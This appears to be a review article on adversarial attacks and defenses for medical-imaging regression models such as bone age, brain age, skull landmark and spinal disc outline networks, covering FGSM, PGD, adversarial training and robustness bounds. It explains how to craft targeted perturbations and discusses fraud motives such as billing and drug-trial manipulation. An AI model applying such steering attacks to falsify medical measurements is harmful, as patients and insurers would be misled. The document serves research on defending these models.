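# Adversarial training, noise augmentation and certified robustness for regression models in medical imaging

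## Continuous predictions from medical images, and what can disturb them

A regression model outputs one or more continuous numbers. In medical imaging, it might use an X-ray or a scan to estimate the age of a child's skeleton, the thickness of a heart wall, the position of an object, or the value of every pixel in a reconstructed image. A classifier instead returns a label from a fixed list, such as "pneumothorax" or "no finding". Most current models of both kinds are neural networks, and they share a weakness that researchers first studied in classifiers. A small, carefully chosen change to the input, often too small for a person to see, can cause a large error in the output.

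Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Defenders can train a model on perturbed images (adversarial training), train it on randomly altered images (noise and spatial augmentation), or average its predictions over many noisy copies of the input (randomized smoothing), which sometimes yields a mathematical guarantee. Researchers designed most of these methods for classifiers. Few studies have tested them directly on medical regression models, and most of those studies date from 2020 to 2022, so it is still fairly unclear how much of the protection carries over.

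### What the models measure

The simplest output is a single number, and bone age is the example most established in clinical practice. Doctors estimate it from an X-ray of a child's hand and wrist and compare it with the child's actual age. They use the result to diagnose growth disorders, follow puberty and decide on growth hormone treatment (*Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders*, 2026). Delayed bone age may indicate poor nutrition or an endocrine disorder, and advanced bone age may indicate precocious puberty. The best entry in the 2017 bone age challenge of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) was off by 4.2 months on average, according to *Adversarial Regression Learning for Bone Age Estimation* (Zhang and Davison, 2021). *External validation of deep learning-based bone-age software* (Lea, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared a commercial product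 with three human readers on 474 children. *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs* (Ridley, 2021) reported a randomized trial at six sites in which radiologists with AI assistance were faster and more accurate overall, though results varied between sites.

Brain age applies a similar idea to MRI scans of the head, though the case for using it clinically is much weaker. A model learns to predict age from the scans of healthy people. Researchers then apply it to other people and treat the gap between predicted and actual age as a sign of fast or slow ageing, as *Brain age prediction from MRI scans in neurodegenerative diseases* (2025) describes. Dörfel, Ozenne and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of brain age using structural magnetic resonance imaging*, ran six public software packages on data from 2,330 participants in an Alzheimer's study. The gap was larger in people with Alzheimer's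 disease, but a plain measurement of grey matter volume separated the groups about as well, and the gap correlated only weakly with later memory decline. For people with normal cognition, the packages' average predictions were between 2 and 12 years too young, even though no one had perturbed the scans.

Other models return several measurements from one image. From a heart scan, they may return the areas of the chambers and the thickness of the muscle wall at several points around the left ventricle. Cardiologists use these measurements to recognise an enlarged or thickened heart and to follow it over time.

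Regression models can also predict coordinates. Orthodontists and surgeons measure angles and distances between anatomical landmarks, and radiotherapy planners need the outlines of tumours and surrounding organs. Predicting an outline is regression when the model returns the positions of points along it. Many systems instead classify each pixel as inside or outside the organ.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) also uses coordinates, but to assess image quality. Its network locates faint cylinders in CT images of a plastic test object and gives a confidence score. The network replaces a human observer, so that physicists can judge image quality at different radiation doses and choose a scanning protocol. The score shows that regression and classification can be hard to separate, because the network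 learns to predict a number between 0 and 1 with a squared-error loss, and the researchers divide that range into four classes only afterwards.

The largest output is a whole image. Long MRI scans are uncomfortable, and patient movement blurs the image, so hospitals want to collect less data per scan. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes the measurement as $y = Ax + n$, where $x$ is the image, $A$ the measurement process, $n$ noise and $y$ the recorded data. When the scanner skips part of the data, $A$ often has no inverse, and many different images fit the same $y$. A reconstruction network estimates $x$ using what it has learned from pairs of measurements and good images. In image synthesis, a related task, a network turns one type of scan into another, such as an MRI scan into a CT-like image for calculating radiotherapy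 dose.

### Budgets and attacks

An attack needs a limit, since otherwise the attacker could replace the image with a different one. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, which caps the size of the perturbation $\delta$. The L-infinity norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, measures this size as the largest change to any single pixel, while the L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, combines the changes over the whole image.

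A perturbation budget means little without its norm, because the L-infinity and L2 norms permit quite different changes. Balli and colleagues used images of 256 × 256 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 1/255 lets all 65,536 pixels shift by one grey level of an 8-bit image. The L2 norm of that shift is 256/255, or about 1, but an L2 budget of 1 also permits turning one black pixel white and leaving the rest unchanged.

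Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the classic explanation of why such small changes matter. They argued that a sensible model of 8-bit images should not respond to changes smaller than the format can store. CT and MRI files usually hold 12 bits or more per pixel, so a shift of 1/255 is well above their storage precision. The paper then considers a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, every change raises the output. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

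In the example above, that comes to about 257 times $m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if all weights have equal size, the typical shift is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about $m$. Choosing the signs carefully therefore moves the output about 256 times as far as choosing them at random. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as an explanation of misclassification, but the argument also applies to linear regression because the quantity that shifts is continuous. They hypothesized that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

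That hypothesis led to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. A classifier has a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when the network with parameters $\theta$ gives a low probability to the correct class $y$ of image $x$. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

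Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each step, a projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget if it has strayed outside:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

PGD became the standard test largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The team started the attack from 100,000 random points inside the budget for each of several test images. The runs found different perturbations but reached very similar losses, without extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This evidence comes from classifiers of small images and does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that gradients fail to find. For a continuous output, the attacker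 must replace the classification loss with a measure of numerical error.

Both attacks need the gradient, and computing it requires access to the model's architecture and weights, called white-box access. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and either queries the model many times and observes its outputs, or builds a substitute model and attacks that to find a perturbation that may also work on the real target. The second approach succeeds surprisingly often, and this property of perturbations is called transfer.

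### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of this loss over all training images. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the model on the perturbed versions, and repeats the process with the updated model. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to every update, so training takes much more computation. The formula doesn't refer to classes, and Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, note that changing the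 loss extends the method to other imaging tasks.

If adversarial training could always find the worst permitted perturbation, a low loss on it would guarantee that no permitted perturbation does much harm. PGD can miss the worst one. A certificate avoids this problem by giving a mathematical bound on how far the prediction can move under any perturbation within the budget. Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images without searching for the model's weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this a very inefficient defence because random noise has almost no effect on average in the directions that most affect the prediction.

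### Attackers, scanners and stress tests

Whether these disturbances matter in a hospital depends on their source. Most arise unintentionally when patients move, scanners add noise, or technicians process images differently. In 2024, researchers at the University of Maryland tested the winning model of the RSNA bone age challenge on rotated and flipped X-rays, X-rays with altered brightness, contrast or resolution, and X-rays with an added left or right marker. The model's information card cites their paper (RSNA, 2024). The model did well on ordinary images from an outside source. On the altered images, it gave inconsistent predictions and made more clinically significant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world*.

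The main reason to worry about deliberate attacks is financial. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and that one estimate put medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. Some providers already choose billing codes to raise their payments. If insurers start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before they pay, anyone who can manipulate the algorithm's output can influence the payment.

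Drug trials create a similar temptation, because regulators increasingly accept measurements from images in place of direct evidence that patients benefit. This scenario is probably the more relevant one for regression models, since a trial endpoint read from a scan is often a number. Dörfel and colleagues direct their warning about brain age partly at trialists who are considering it as an endpoint.

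Finlayson and colleagues also explained why a fraudster might perturb a scan instead of submitting another patient's. Retinal images and X-rays are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a swap, but a perturbed image still comes from the right patient. Hospitals are also slow to fix software. As recently as 2013, most still used a diagnostic coding system from 1978.

Most medical software, however, is closed. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, considered white-box access unlikely because vendors disclose so little, but conceded that transfer can make even a fully black-box attack quite efficient. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, measured how well attacks transfer, using classifiers for eye,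 chest and lymph node images. Attacks transferred far better when the substitute and target models had both been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. They transferred considerably worse when the two models had been trained on different medical data, and worse still when their architectures also differed. A vendor's product trained on private hospital data is therefore harder to attack than the models in a typical laboratory demonstration.

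Someone who can alter a scan before it reaches the model can perhaps alter the report as well, which may be easier. Bortsova and colleagues replied that manipulated images may be harder to detect than manipulated diagnostic codes, and that many of the likely attackers already work inside the healthcare system. They also cited an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers. Being able to read a stored image does not mean being able to change one before a model processes it, but the finding raises doubts about how well medical images are protected. The fraud cases are hypothetical and depend on insurers and regulators handing decisions to algorithms, so they are a better reason to defend an automated billing check than a bone age tool whose output a radiologist reads beside the X-ray.

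A worst-case test is useful even if no attacker ever appears, because it can reveal weaknesses that good average performance does not. Mercolli and colleagues illustrated this with a network that marks the liver on CT scans. It performed well on ordinary test images, but a barely visible one-step FGSM perturbation clearly spoiled the outline. They argued that vendors should state a threat model, meaning the attacker's assumed goal, knowledge and capabilities, and document how the product performs under it. The objection about closed software does not apply here, because the vendor has the weights and can run the white-box attack itself.

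This kind of stress test covers only perturbations within the budget. A model that withstands every perturbation of a given size also withstands scanner noise of that size. But a patient who moves, or a technician who rotates the film, usually changes many pixels by much more than the budget allows. A low attacked error (the model's error on test images after an attack with a stated budget) is therefore not evidence that the model stays accurate under such movement. The Maryland tests, in turn, do not measure the worst case.

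### Another use of the word "adversarial"

Zhang and Davison's *Adversarial Regression Learning for Bone Age Estimation* addresses differences between training and test data, not defence against attacks. The challenge's 200 test X-rays differed visibly from its 12,611 training X-rays, and the children in the test set were on average two years younger. One part of the network is trained to tell from the extracted image features whether an X-ray belongs to the training set or the test set. Another part learns features that make this impossible, so that what the model has learned on the training images applies better to the test images.

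Two parts of one network compete, and the method uses no perturbed images or perturbation budget. Mercolli and colleagues noted that adversarial training formally resembles such two-player setups, which is presumably why both are called adversarial. Zhang and Davison reported an average error of 3.01 months, against 3.93 for the best earlier method in their comparison. This is clean error, measured on unperturbed images, and the network had already processed the test X-rays, without their ages, during training.

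## How an attack on a continuous prediction works

An attack on a classifier either changes the predicted class or fails. Dong and colleagues define an adversarial example accordingly, as an image, perturbed within the budget, for which the model's output differs from the correct label. This definition is nearly useless for regression, because almost every unaltered X-ray would qualify. A model that predicts a child's bone age as 10.3 years when the correct age is 10.2 has already missed the label. Researchers attacking a regression model therefore have to report how far the prediction moved, or choose a distance that counts as success.

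*From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks, includes a test with 1,200 face photographs on a model that estimates age. The test set a boundary 4 years either side of the clean prediction, or 4% of the 0-to-100 age range. One of the four attacks, DeepFool, searches for the shortest route across a class boundary, so it can't run on a regression model until someone defines a boundary. An error of 4 years is modest for an adult's face, but it would be very large for a child's hand X-ray, where good models err by a few months.

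Balli and colleagues (2026) also reported success rates, both for their CT model's confidence score and for the position it predicts. They trained five versions of the model, each on four-fifths of 30,000 images, and attacked them with a one-step gradient method. In their illustrated example, a perturbation of size 0.01, too faint to see, changed the class. These classes are ranges of a continuous score, so an image whose score is already near a boundary needs only a small change in score to switch class. The success rate therefore depends on where the researchers set the boundaries as well as on how sensitive the network is.

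### What the attacker can aim for

The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain misclassification also shows how far a continuous prediction can move. Suppose such a model estimates age from 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 years per unit of intensity (positive for some pixels, negative for others), and the budget lets every pixel change by 0.01. An attacker who matches each change to the sign of its weight shifts the age by

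$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1 \text{ year}.$$

If random noise replaces the attacker and is drawn uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01 for each pixel, its standard deviation is $0.01/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.0058. The shift in predicted age then has a standard deviation of $0.01 \times 0.0058 \times \sqrt{10{,}000}$, or about 0.006 years (roughly two days). Someone who tested this model only with noise would conclude that it was extremely stable.

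The gap between the worst case and the effect of random noise depends on how many pixels the model uses. If 100 pixels had a weight of 1 and the rest had a weight of 0, the worst case would still be 1 year, but the same noise would shift the predicted age by about 0.06 years, ten times as much as before. This second model would also be much more vulnerable to an attack with an L2 budget. With a budget of 1, an attacker could shift the first model's prediction by at most 1 year, but could shift the second's by 10 years by changing each of the 100 pixels by 0.1.

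In the first model, suppose the clean prediction is 10.5 years. The attacker can raise it to 11.5, lower it to 9.5, or use part of the budget to reach any value in between. For a neural network with a single output, the predictions the attacker could reach also form an unbroken interval, because the network is a continuous function of the image and the permitted images form one connected set. The two ends of this interval are hard to find because a gradient search can miss them.

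The attacker's aim determines what the search optimizes. Writing $f$ for the model, $y$ for the true value and $t$ for a value of the attacker's choice, the options are:

- to make the error as large as possible, by maximizing $(f(x+\delta)-y)^2$;
- to push the prediction up or down, by maximizing $f(x+\delta)$ or $-f(x+\delta)$;
- to steer the prediction to a chosen value, by minimizing $(f(x+\delta)-t)^2$.

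Researchers who stress-test a model usually care about the largest error, which a fraudster would rarely want. Someone who wants a drug to look effective, for example, needs the measurement to move in one direction, and an equally large error in the other direction would make the drug look less effective. Steering the prediction to a chosen value is more discreet still, because the attacker can pick a number that looks plausible for the patient. When the model returns many numbers, the attack sums the squared differences over the coordinates of a contour or every pixel of a reconstructed image.

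### When the gradient vanishes

The most obvious way to adapt a classifier attack is to run FGSM or PGD on the squared error, and it has a flaw. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla_x \,(f(x)-y)^2 = 2\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla_x f(x).$$

The factor $f(x)-y$ is the residual, the difference between the prediction and the true value. If the prediction is exactly right, the residual is zero and so is the whole gradient, however strongly the model responds to its input. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged. PGD does too if it starts from the clean image, because the gradient is zero at every step. The test would record an attacked error of zero, even though the model might be very fragile on that image.

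The prediction rarely equals the true value exactly when the output has several decimal places. But if the attacker doesn't know the true value and uses the model's own clean prediction instead, the residual starts at zero for every image. Classifiers mostly avoid this problem because they never assign the correct class a probability of exactly 1. The gradient of the usual classification loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident in that class, but taking the gradient's sign restores the full step size.

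With a random start, the attacker first adds a little random noise within the budget, which moves the prediction slightly off the reference value and restores the gradient. The attack then continues in whichever direction the noise happened to move the prediction. Attacking the output directly removes this dependence on chance. The gradient of $f(x+\delta)$ contains no residual, so the attacker can run one search to raise the prediction and another to lower it, then keep the larger error, though this doubles the computation.

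When the residual isn't zero, FGSM on the squared error follows its sign, raising a prediction that is already too high and lowering one that is already too low. This is the right choice for a linear model, because the prediction can shift equally far both ways and the attack adds to the existing error. A neural network may respond unequally. For example, if a prediction is 0.1 years too high and an attacker could raise it by at most 0.5 years or lower it by at most 2, the squared-error attack reaches an error of 0.6 years, while lowering the prediction could produce an error of 1.9 years. A published error under attack may therefore understate the model's vulnerability if it comes from a squared-error attack alone.

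### Two definitions of attacked error

Researchers can measure an attack's damage as the distance from the attacked prediction to either the true value or the clean prediction, and the two distances can differ a lot. In the linear example, suppose the true age is 10 years and the clean prediction is 10.5. An upward attack to 11.5 leaves the prediction 1.5 years from the true age and 1 year from the clean prediction. A downward attack to 9.5 also moves the prediction by 1 year, but the error stays at half a year.

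An attack can make a biased model look more accurate. The brain age packages that Dörfel and colleagues compared underestimated the ages of people with normal cognition, so a perturbation that added two years to every prediction would probably reduce their measured error.

The distance from the clean prediction doesn't measure accuracy. A model that predicted 10 years for every X-ray would be useless, but its predictions would never change under attack. The distance from the true value would expose this model's errors, but on its own it doesn't distinguish a model that was already inaccurate from one that the attack made inaccurate. Reporting the clean error alongside the attacked error helps with both problems.

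Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, proved how closely the two measures are related. They start from the true regression function $f$, the average outcome for a given input, and an estimate $\hat f$ that a model has learned from data. An observed label $Y$ equals $f(X)$ plus random error $\xi$. In bone age, for instance, $\xi$ would include some of the disagreement between the doctors who read the X-rays. Their main measure is the worst squared distance from the truth over all permitted perturbed inputs $X'$, averaged over patients:

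$$R = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{X'} |\hat f(X') - f(X)|^2.$$

The clean prediction enters through a second quantity, which is the training objective of a well-known defence called TRADES:

$$T = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f(X)-Y)^2 + \sup_{X'} (\hat f(X')-\hat f(X))^2\right].$$

It adds the ordinary squared error to the worst squared movement away from the clean prediction. No model can remove the random error in the labels, so Peng and Yang subtract it, and they show that

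$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(T - \mathbb{E}|\xi|^2\right) \;\le\; R \;\le\; 2\left(T - \mathbb{E}|\xi|^2\right).$$

The constants come from algebra. After the subtraction, the middle of the calculation contains only the squared clean error $C$ and the worst squared movement $S$. The distance from the truth is at most the clean error plus the movement, and since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2+2b^2$, $R \le 2(C+S)$. Leaving the image unchanged is always permitted, so $C \le R$. The same inequality then gives $S \le 2R + 2C \le 4R$, so $C+S \le 5R$. For the child in the example, $C$ is 0.25, $S$ is 1 and $R$ is 2.25, which lies between $C = 0.25$ and $2(C+S) = 2.5$.

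A model with low clean error and little movement therefore also stays close to the truth under attack, and vice versa. However, the factors of 5 and 2 are loose enough to allow a tenfold difference, so nobody can precisely convert one study's attacked error into another's. The bound is also for mean squared error, whereas medical studies often report absolute or root mean squared error.

The same paper shows that the lowest error any method can guarantee is, up to constants, the sum of the ordinary error and a term that grows with the size of the perturbation. This second term dominates once the perturbation exceeds a critical size, and below that size it doesn't change the order of the total. As training data grows, the ordinary error falls and the critical size shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that inputs fill a cube without gaps, but medical images occupy a tiny part of the space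 of possible pixel values, so a hospital can't use the theorem to work out what perturbation size is safe for a particular scanner.

### Brain age, and one perturbation for many scans

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Anatomical context protects deep learning from adversarial perturbations in medical imaging*, attacked two models that predict a person's age from a 3D MRI scan of the brain. One was a conventional deep network, and the other was a hybrid that also received features informed by brain anatomy. Perturbations too faint to see caused significant errors in the predicted age, but the hybrid was much more robust.

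The team also found that a single perturbation could cause such errors across large batches of images. A linear model has the same gradient for every scan, so a perturbation that adds a year to one prediction adds a year to all of them. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so the success of a shared perturbation means that the gradients have a good deal in common. This may be partly because researchers usually align brain scans to a standard template before analysis, which puts each structure in roughly the same place in every scan.

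A shared perturbation is more practical for an attacker than one computed separately for each patient, because the attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to every scan that passes through compromised software. It would have limited use in a drug trial, however. If it shifted everyone's predicted brain age by about the same amount, the difference between the treated and untreated groups would barely change. To change that difference, the attacker would need to know who belonged to which group.

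The hybrid resisted the attack better, but whether a similar model would do so may depend on whether the attack can also change the anatomical measurements. If a model adds a contribution from the pixels to one from the measurements, and the attack alters the pixels while the measurements stay fixed, the attack can't change the measurements' contribution. The more the model relies on that contribution, the less the attack can change the prediction. If software computes the measurements from the perturbed scan, however, an attacker could try to distort them too. Extra features are therefore a promising defence, but a convincing test has to let the attack act through the software that produces them.

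This evidence is several years old. A limited search of 2025 and 2026 preprints found no gradient-based attack on a bone age model, and the closest recent medical case was the CT model of Balli and colleagues.

### Landmarks on skull X-rays

Networks that locate anatomical landmarks often output maps from which the coordinates are then computed. *Miss the Point* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical example for side-view skull X-rays. For each of 19 landmarks, the network produces a heatmap, an image that is brightest at the landmark and fades with distance along a bell curve. It also produces two offset maps, which record how far each pixel lies from the landmark horizontally and vertically. Every pixel with a heatmap value of at least 0.6 then votes for the position its offsets imply, and the position with the most votes becomes the prediction.

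The team chose a curve width of 40 pixels, so the voting pixels fill a disc about 40 pixels in radius, which contains some 5,000 pixels. The vote makes the prediction accurate, with average errors of 1.24 and 1.61 mm on two test sets, close to those of the best published methods. But it also keeps the final coordinate from responding smoothly to the image, because a slight change in the offsets may leave the winner in place and a slightly larger one may replace it.

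The attack avoids this problem by working on the maps. The attacker chooses new positions for some landmarks, draws the heatmaps and offset maps that would produce them, and keeps the network's original maps for the other landmarks. The attack then changes the image step by step, as in PGD, but each step reduces the difference between the network's maps and the attacker's. Some landmarks are harder to move than others, so the team weighted each landmark's loss in proportion to its current size to concentrate the search on the harder ones. After 300 steps, 82% of the targeted landmarks were within 4 mm of the attacker's chosen position, compared with 72% without the weighting.

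To make the test hard, the team twice picked a random set of landmarks for each of 250 X-rays and gave each landmark a random target point in a square about 150 mm wide. The results below are for 300-step attacks at different L-infinity budgets, in grey levels on a scale of 256. For the targeted landmarks, the distance is from the target point, so a small number means the attack worked.

| Budget (grey levels) | Mean distance from target (mm) | Median distance from target (mm) | Targeted landmarks within 4 mm of target | Other landmarks still within 4 mm |
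|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 1.2% | 95.4% |
| 1 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 9.7% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 43.3 | 34.1 | 38.3% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 22.7 | 0.5 | 68.5% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 12.3 | 0.42 | 82.2% | 92.8% |
| 16 | 9.0 | 0.42 | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 32 | 7.9 | 0.42 | 88.2% | 92.1% |

After attacks with a budget of 8, the median distance between a targeted landmark and its chosen position was 0.42 mm, little more than one pixel of the resized image, but the mean was 12.3 mm. The 18% of landmarks that missed by more than 4 mm must have been at least about 50 mm away on average. So the attack usually either moved a landmark almost exactly to its target or left it far away, which looks more like the success or failure of an attack on a classifier than the steady change in the linear model's prediction. Heatmaps and voting probably explain this, since reaching a distant target requires the bright disc to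 disappear from one place and appear in another.

One demonstration attack moved all 19 predicted landmarks on an X-ray to spell MICCAI, the name of a conference. It used a perturbation budget of 8 and took 3,000 steps, or ten minutes on a graphics processor. No orthodontist would accept such a result, and many of the random targets would look just as absurd. A shift of a few millimetres could change a measured angle without attracting attention and might well be easier to achieve, but the experiment didn't test such shifts. The attack also relied on white-box access.

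Yao and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, their attack was the first targeted one on multiple landmark detection. However, Qiu et al. (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, had already moved the predicted landmarks on photographs of faces, rotating the eye coordinates by 90 degrees in one task and pushing all points out of a chosen box in another. They edited visible attributes of the face instead of adding a faint perturbation, and for landmarks they showed example images without success rates. The claim to be first is therefore better supported for medical images than for landmark detection in general.

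Landmarks that lie close together were the hardest to move to the attacker's targets. Yao and colleagues measured each landmark's isolation as the average distance to its five nearest neighbours, and found that crowded landmarks, such as those around the chin and nose, ended up further from their targets than isolated ones. Crowded landmarks sit next to each other in every training image, and the network has apparently learned to place them together, which makes it harder for an attacker to send them to different places. The team suggested that a defence could exploit this coupling.

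## Adversarial training for measurements and coordinates

Researchers have tried adversarial training on models that outline spinal discs, locate landmarks in skull X-rays or find objects in CT images. Limited searches, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no study that tried it on models that estimate bone age or brain age. For heart measurements, *Steerable Pyramid Transform Enables Robust Left Ventricle Quantification* (2022) instead used a fixed image transform inside the model and ordinary changes to the training images, such as rotation and contrast adjustment. Its test set had only 29 patients.

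### One training step

Take again the child whose true bone age is 10 years, with a clean prediction of 10.5 and an attacked prediction of 11.5. The trainer holds the model's parameters fixed and runs PGD on the X-ray, which raises the squared error from 0.25 to 2.25. The training loss is the average of the two, 1.25:

$$L_{\text{train}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x)-y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x+\delta)-y)^2.$$

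The trainer then adjusts the parameters to lower this average and discards the perturbed image, because the next attack has to target the updated model.

The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues uses only the attacked loss. Giving the clean and attacked losses equal weight is a compromise that keeps ordinary images in the training. *Adversarial Robustness Study of Convolutional Neural Network for Lumbar Disk Shape Reconstruction* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2021), *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs* (Ma and Liang, 2022) and the CT work of Balli and colleagues (2026) all use equal weights.

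The perturbed X-ray keeps the label of 10 years. This assumes that the perturbation is too faint to change what a doctor would read from the image, which is reasonable for small budgets. With a large budget, the attack could hide the structure that the model is supposed to measure, and the model would then learn to guess.

Preparing the perturbed images once in advance would take much less computation than running a new attack at every update. Balli and colleagues tried a similar approach in preliminary experiments, repeatedly retraining their network on images perturbed against its previous version, but it became no more robust. They then switched to attacking the current model during training, and all their positive results come from that method.

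### What the attack adds to the loss

For a linear model, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, which shows what adversarial training penalises. Write the model as $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and its residual on a training image as $r = f(x) - y$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the residual to $r + w\cdot\delta$. The largest possible value of $w\cdot\delta$ under a budget $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, defined as the maximum of $w\cdot\delta$ over all $\delta$ of size 1 or less. Reversing the perturbation gives $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The attacker does most damage by pushing in the direction of the existing error, so

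$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}(f(x+\delta)-y)^2 = \left(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\right)^2.$$

If the budget uses the L-infinity norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The L2 norm is its own dual. Of the two linear age models in the discussion of attacks, one has 10,000 weights of 0.01 and the other has 100 weights of 1. Their absolute weights both add up to 100, so L-infinity training penalises them equally. Their L2 norms are 1 and 10, so L2 training strongly favours the model that spreads its weight over many pixels. The choice of norm therefore affects how the trained model distributes its weight, as well as which attacks it resists.

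Expanding the square separates the ordinary error from the penalty:

$$r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_* + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

With an L2 budget, the last term is the penalty of ridge regression, a standard method that discourages large weights by adding $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the squared error. The middle term has no counterpart there. It grows with the residual, so noisier data automatically bring a stronger penalty. (Averaging with the clean loss, as in the training step above, halves both penalty terms.)

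*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) proves the same formula for kernel methods, which fit a linear model to transformed inputs, when the perturbation is applied after the transformation. It also shows that choosing a good $\varepsilon$ doesn't require knowing how noisy the labels are, whereas choosing a good $\lambda$ in ridge regression does. In the paper's experiments, a default $\varepsilon$ often did about as well as ridge regression with a carefully tuned $\lambda$. This result is about accuracy on clean data, for which $\varepsilon$ can shrink as the training set grows, but a defender who expects perturbations of a certain size can't shrink it.

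The penalty reduces accuracy more for some patients than for others. Suppose a linear model predicts every child's age exactly, and the permitted perturbation can shift each prediction by 1 year. Shrinking all the weights by 10% (and adjusting $b$ to keep the average right) reduces that shift to 0.9 years, but it also pulls every prediction 10% of the way towards the average age. The attacked error falls from 1 to 0.95 years for a child half a year from the average, but rises from 1 to 1.2 years for a child 3 years from it. Training lowers the average loss, so if the permitted perturbation is large and most patients are close to average, it will make predictions less accurate for unusual patients. This would bias bone age predictions for the youngest and oldest children, and in measurements of heart wall thickness it would understate the abnormal values that cardiologists are looking for.

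Deep networks have no such formula, so adversarial training approximates the worst perturbation with PGD. But within a small enough budget, a network is roughly linear around each image, with the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ in place of $w$. Adversarial training should therefore make the prediction less sensitive to small pixel changes around each training image, and perhaps pull unusual measurements towards the average. The second effect would be easy to check by reporting errors separately for abnormal cases, but Chen et al. and Ma and Liang reported only average errors.

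### Outlines of spinal discs

Chen and colleagues ran the most informative trial. Doctors judge the degeneration of the discs between the lumbar vertebrae partly by their shape, and the team wanted to know whether a network could measure that shape without human supervision. They had MRI scans of 100 patients, 80 for training and 20 for testing, and three experts agreed on the disc outlines in the midline slice of each scan. The team cropped a square around each of the five discs in a slice and resized it to 128 × 128 pixels. Each outline has 176 points, so the network must predict 352 coordinates.

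Eighty patients is a small number for training a deep network, so the team generated artificial discs. They built three statistical shape models of the outlines in the training set, using the 3, 5 or 10 main patterns of variation, which account for 70.5%, 82.2% and 91.4% of the total variation respectively. From each model they drew 640,000 new outlines, then warped real images to match them.

The network has two outputs. An encoder condenses the image into a set of features, and a few more layers predict the outline from them. A decoder expands the same features into a map that labels each pixel as disc or background. One network therefore does both regression and classification on the same images.

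The team trained a network in five ways on each of the three sets of artificial discs. Adversarial training used a 20-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.07, or about 18 grey levels of an 8-bit image. The team didn't use a larger budget because images perturbed by more than 0.1 look very different from real scans. The random-noise arm added uniform noise with an amplitude of up to 0.07. Testing used a 100-step attack.

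The results below are for the networks trained on the widest range of shapes. Overlap is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two regions share divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means they share no area. The contour columns show the effect of attacks on the contour, and the segmentation column shows that of attacks on the pixel map.

| Training | Contour error, clean | Contour error at 0.07 | Contour overlap at 0.07 | Segmentation overlap at 0.07 |
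|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.69 | 23.04 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Random noise | 1.68 | 24.44 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial, attacking the contour | 2.01 | 4.28 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial, attacking the segmentation | 1.95 | 6.29 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial, attacking both | 1.96 | 4.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

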